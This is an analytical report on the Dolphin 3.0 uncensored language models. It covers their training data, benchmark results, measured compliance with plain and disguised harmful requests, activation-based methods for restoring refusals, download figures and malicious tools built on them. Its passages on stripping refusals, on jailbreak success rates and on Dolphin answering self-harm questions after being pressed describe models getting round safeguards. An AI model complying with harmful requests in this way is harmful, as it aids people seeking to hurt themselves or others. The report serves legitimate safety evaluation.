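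Hartford made Dolphin 3.0 with Ben Gitter and a contributor known as BlouseJury. They used several base models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 3B* and *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.2 1B* describe smaller versions trained on the same datasets. Crusoe, Akash and Lazarus provided processors for training, and Cerebras ran the models that labelled the data.

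Hartford and colleagues thank the creators of these public datasets:

- for programming, two sets from OpenCoder and two from M-A-P
- for mathematics, two NuminaMath sets and Microsoft's Orca-Math
- for function calling, a set from Nous Research
- for general instructions, Microsoft's Orca-AgentInstruct, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 mixture and Hugging Face's SmolTalk

Quixi AI hosts labelled copies of four of the sources, with about 5.5 million examples in total, so that other developers can filter the data themselves. The size of the final training set is unclear.

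The team filtered the data with a reward model from a group called RLHFlow. A reward model scores each answer by estimating how much people would like it, which helps a developer find poor answers among millions. In 2023 Hartford had mainly looked for refusals and bias. A reward model can judge quality more broadly, but it learned its preferences from somebody, so the question of whose bias the filter adds still applies. The team does not say what score an answer needed or how many answers it removed.

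The team also used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, to "augment" the data. The card does not specify whether the model wrote new examples, rewrote existing answers or did both. Either way, Hartford no longer depended on OpenAI's models for new material, although some of the public datasets, such as Orca-Math, contain GPT-4's answers.

Very little of the Orca replication was left in Dolphin 3.0. Hartford had started Dolphin because he doubted that Microsoft would release the Orca data, but for 3.0 he could download Microsoft data with Orca in the name. The model card doesn't mention FLAN or the 2023 Dolphin dataset. The team may still have used them, since the card's list is meant to thank other people, but they were clearly no longer the main source of training data.

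The reasoning version was closer to Orca's explanation tuning. Its makers trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model for three passes on 800,000 reasoning traces, which are records of a model working through a problem before it answers.

Hartford also changed how he described the models. From 2.0 to 2.9.3, he called Dolphin uncensored in each model card and advised operators to add their own alignment layer before offering it as a service. He dropped both statements from the 3.0 card, though he still links to his 2023 post on uncensored models and tells readers that they decide the guidelines. He now calls Dolphin "the ultimate general purpose local model" and lists coding, mathematics and agents as its first uses.

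### dphn, Quixi AI and the Venice Edition

Dolphin later moved to an organisation called dphn. An older version of the Cognitive Computations page shows that an account named dphnAI updated a Dolphin model there before the models moved to a separate dphn page. Older releases moved too, and the page for *Dolphin 2.2 70B* now begins with links to dphn's website and chat service. Cognitive Computations, renamed Quixi AI, now directs people looking for Dolphin to dphn. In May 2026 Hartford introduced himself as Dolphin's creator in a post about his new programming language.

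In 2025 dphn worked with Venice.ai, an online AI service, on a model for Venice's users. Featherless' *dphn/Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition* (2025) dates it to 12 June, and dphn's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition* page lists its licence as Apache 2.0. The model card, reproduced in Andri1's copy of *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, says the goal was "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". Training ran on eight Nvidia B200 processors from the company Targon. Venice made the model its default under the name Venice Uncensored, so people could use a Dolphin model without downloading anything. The card still recommends a permissive system prompt to minimise refusals.

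Sources disagree on which model dphn started from. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) listing names the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small, while the copy on Hugging Face names the base model. If OpenRouter is right, dphn had to train away whatever refusals Mistral had put into its assistant, whereas Hartford had usually started from a base model. The Venice Edition uses Mistral's chat format instead of ChatML, which is consistent with starting from the instruction-tuned version but doesn't settle the question.

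## What tests and usage figures show

Hartford's team released Dolphin 3.0 without any test results of its own. The evaluation section of the model card for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version is still marked "TBD". The card also lists scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran thousands of open models through the same six tests.

### Knowledge, reasoning and instructions

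| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions about the form of an answer | 76.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve 23 kinds of difficult reasoning and language task | 27.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with ten options each | 22.13 |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from high-school competitions | 10.50 |
| MuSR | Solve long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | 8.97 |
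| GPQA | Answer PhD-level science questions | 4.36 |
| Average | | 24.97 |

The low scores look worse than they are. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing earns 0 and answering everything correctly earns 100, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gets 25% right, and Dolphin's 4.36 means it answered about 28% correctly. That is barely better than chance, but it was normal at the time. Meta's Llama 3 assistant with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times Dolphin's size, scored 4.92 on GPQA and averaged 36.67 over the six tests. The best model when Hugging Face introduced these tests averaged 43.02.

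About half of the points in Dolphin's average come from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as including a certain keyword, and ignores the quality of the content. A score of 76 is encouraging for a model that operators are supposed to steer with a system prompt. But IFEval doesn't test what a model does when a user's request conflicts with an operator's rule, which would be the hardest case for Hartford's two-layer design.

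Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, according to a March 2025 post by burtenshaw, so it has no scores for most of the models people might now use instead. Newer models have quickly overtaken Dolphin's base model, though. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* page ranks the base model 197th of 237, down from 30th of 67 when Meta released it in July 2024. It scores 23% on MATH Level 5 and 27% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions, while the best scores Epoch lists are 98% and 96%. Epoch's test conditions may have differed from Hugging Face's, so the 23% doesn't prove that Dolphin lost half of its base model's mathematical ability.

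A fairer comparison is with the assistants that Meta and Alibaba made from the same base models. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both kinds of model on the older MMLU test of general knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Dolphin scored 59.0 and Meta's assistant 68.0. The gap was slightly larger between the 1-billion-parameter models, which scored 35.3 and 46.0. But the Dolphin built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.7, close to the 65.4 of Alibaba's own assistant.

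Hartford's team trained all three on the same datasets, so the data alone can't explain why only two fell well behind. Removing refusals doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the Qwen version also lost many of its refusals but kept nearly all of its knowledge. Meta may have done more than Alibaba to raise its assistants' scores.

Both Llama versions of Dolphin did beat Meta's assistants by more than 2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. All three Dolphins did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by 4.0 to 9.2 points. That could matter to someone who chooses Dolphin for frank answers, although Hugging Face dropped this test from its leaderboard partly because some developers had included it in their training data. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral version scored 26.6 on an easy science test, close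 to guessing, while the 1-billion-parameter Dolphin scored 65.7, so the Mistral version's score is probably a testing error.

### Responses to harmful requests

Abu Shairah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could put refusals back into models that lacked them. To get a baseline, they gave each model 550 harmful requests from 11 categories. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each response as safe or unsafe. The harm refusal rate in the table is the share classified as safe. The last two columns give the share of attempts that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a test that disguises harmful requests to get them past a model's limits.

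| Base model | Harm refusal: Dolphin 3.0 | Harm refusal: maker's assistant | Disguised requests: Dolphin 3.0 | Disguised requests: maker's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 79.5% | 98.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 14.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter Dolphin gave unsafe responses to about 188 of the 550 requests, while Meta's assistant did so for about 10. The Mistral version of Dolphin is three times as large but did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, with a harm refusal rate of 64.4%.

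For disguised requests, the base model matters a great deal. Alibaba's small assistant complied almost as often as the Dolphin built on the same base, so that Dolphin offers little extra to someone who already knows how to disguise a request. Dolphin offers such a person much more when compared with Meta's assistants. For plain requests, which anyone can type, Dolphin was much more compliant in all three pairs.

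The harm refusal rate of 65.8% counts all safe responses, so Dolphin may have declined fewer than two-thirds of the requests. A response can also be safe because the model gives a warning, keeps to harmless generalities or misunderstands the question. At one point Abu Shairah and colleagues call the measure the "safe response rate", which is a better name. The result depends heavily on the questions and the judge. On two other collections of harmful requests, with a different model judging, the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin gave harmful answers 20.6% and 54.7% of the time.

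A test that scores one response per request also doesn't measure what happens when the user insists. In 2023, 404 Media asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 version of Dolphin about self-harm and about persecuting a minority. Dolphin first warned the reporter, in one case giving a helpline number, and then complied when pressed. ChatGPT declined both questions. A test like the one by Abu Shairah and colleagues might have counted Dolphin's first answers as safe. The reporter also asked about a racist claim. Dolphin rejected it as unscientific, while Hartford's older uncensored WizardLM responded that there was some evidence for it. These were a handful of questions from one journalist, but they show that an uncensored model can still disagree with its user.

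Abu Shairah and colleagues also gave the models 512 everyday instructions. The Dolphins complied with all of them, and the assistants from Meta and Alibaba in the table complied with more than 99%, so Dolphin's willingness to answer is little advantage for everyday work. The sample probably contained few of the violent scenes or questions about sex that Hartford had in mind, and a test made up of those would be a better measure of needless refusals.

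### Why a model without refusals in its data still refuses

Hartford had noticed the problem before he made Dolphin. He wrote in *Based-30b* that two of his earlier models, "despite being trained with no refusals, were still refusing". He concluded that each base model has its own opinions, which depend on the text it was trained on. To bring these out, he fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on a very small set of conversations that taught it to share its views. The resulting model criticised capitalism and defended sexual minorities, positions Hartford said he hadn't taught it.

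Hartford's explanation for the refusals is plausible, but the opinions are weak evidence for it. His training conversations included an interview in which an engineer discussed the supposed feelings of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, with it, so the new model had an example of how a chatbot with an inner life should talk.

The other obvious explanation, that the filter missed some refusals, is hard to rule out, but filtering can work well on stock wording. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues searched samples of 500 answers from ten datasets for common refusal phrases. They found none in the one dataset whose makers had removed refusals, and an average of 58 in the seven ordinary ones. Such a search can't find evasive answers in unusual words, so a model could still learn evasion from data that passes it.

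Hartford and colleagues don't mention removing refusals from the public datasets they used for Dolphin 3.0, so some of its safe responses may come from those datasets rather than from the base models.

In the Hugging Face thread *Is this really uncensored*, one user gave the same advice Hartford had given his reader, to use the system prompt, or to try a different version of Dolphin. A permissive system prompt would probably lower the harm refusal rates in the table.

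### Putting refusals back

Abu Shairah and colleagues' own method works on activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They ran 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. Without further training, they then made a small permanent change to the model's weights that pushes its activations in that direction.

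This backfired with most Dolphins because the models refused too rarely for the comparison to reveal the right direction. The Qwen version's harm refusal rate fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. Only the 8-billion-parameter version improved, to 88.9%, and Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that uncensoring had not completely erased its safety signal. But Hartford's team had started from Meta's base model rather than its assistant, so there was no safety training to erase, and the signal must have come from the base model or from Dolphin's own data.

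The method worked much better when the researchers gave each Dolphin a system prompt telling it to reject harmful requests and measured the direction with the prompt in place before removing it. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose to 100% for the 8-billion-parameter version, 92% for the Mistral version and 86% for the Qwen version, but only 46% for the smallest Dolphin. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points, and the models still complied with at least 99.4% of everyday instructions.

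This is good evidence for Hartford's view that an operator can add limits to a compliant model afterwards, and the added layer adds very little overhead. But the protection is weak, since the Dolphin that scored 100% on plain requests still complied with 82.8% of the disguised ones, compared with 14.8% for the assistant Meta had trained to refuse. The researchers removed the system prompt before testing, so their results don't measure how well Dolphin follows written rules alone, which is the method its makers recommend.

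In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs repeats Venice's claim that the Venice Edition of Dolphin has a 2.2% refusal rate. This figure is not comparable with the 64.4% for the Mistral version of Dolphin 3.0, because Venice reported refusals, while Llama Guard counted every safe response. Venice also has a commercial reason to want a low number.

### Downloads and users

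In December 2025, Ollama listed eight Dolphin models with about 6.6 million downloads in total. Dolphin 3.0 had 3.5 million, more than the other seven combined. The version built on Microsoft's Phi-2 came second, with about 850,000. It was one of the smallest, at 2.7 billion parameters, which suggests that many people wanted a model their own computer could run easily.

Dolphin 3.0 had reached 3.8 million downloads by June 2026, according to Ollama's *dolphin3* page. Most came in the first eleven months or so and only about 300,000 in the next six, so interest had clearly dropped. In August 2026, Hugging Face still showed 92,782 downloads of the 8-billion-parameter version for the preceding month.

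These figures count file requests rather than users. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file that comes with the model. This includes requests that only ask for information about the file, so a program checking for an update can add to the total. Hugging Face also states that its figures "are not deduplicated by user". A company that downloads the model again each time it starts a server could account for hundreds of downloads, and someone who tried Dolphin once and deleted it counts as much as someone who uses it every day.

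The figures can also be too low. They leave out copies that other people have uploaded under their own names. 10a Labs found 73 such repackaged copies of the Venice Edition alone. One download can also serve many people, as when Venice made its Dolphin the default model.

OpenRouter offers the Venice Edition of Dolphin at $0.20 per million input tokens. Among public apps that use the model there, SillyTavern, a program popular for roleplay with fictional characters, is the second-largest source of traffic, at 409 million tokens. This fits Hartford's argument that fiction is a major legitimate use. But the figure covers only people who reach the model through OpenRouter, and it doesn't show whether the traffic came from a few heavy users or many occasional ones.

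### What developers build

10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Dolphin accounted for 499 of them, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's share mainly to Ollama, where a developer can add Dolphin with a single command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%.

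Most of these projects are small. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly seven each. Only 109 applications used models from a producer called huihui-ai, but those had 4,264 stars in total. Dolphin is therefore common in this software, but the most popular applications don't necessarily use it.

General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each, and sexual roleplay and storytelling about 6%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. These shares cover all uncensored models, and Dolphin's own mix may be different. But some of the malicious tools do use Dolphin, including a hacking assistant and a malware generator that one developer built on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral.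 10a Labs notes that such tools get their malicious purpose from the prompts and software around the model, without further changes to the model.

The 25% figure is uncertain. A language model sorted the applications in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgements or measure how often it was wrong. The model put the other 75% in an "ambiguous" category, for software that could serve both good and bad purposes, and classed none as harmless. That seems harsh for a document summariser whose developer picked Dolphin because it was on Ollama's list. The search also covered only public code. Both criminals and ordinary businesses have good reasons to keep their tools private, so it is hard to guess which way the sample is skewed.

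Dolphin's lead may not last. In late 2025 a free program appeared that removes refusals from an existing assistant with one command, so users don't need to assemble a dataset or fine-tune the model. By early 2026, 54% of the new uncensored models 10a Labs found were made with it, and the number of uncensored models appearing each month had risen from about 89 to about 338. People who want Meta's or Alibaba's latest assistant without refusals can now make one at home instead of waiting for a new Dolphin.
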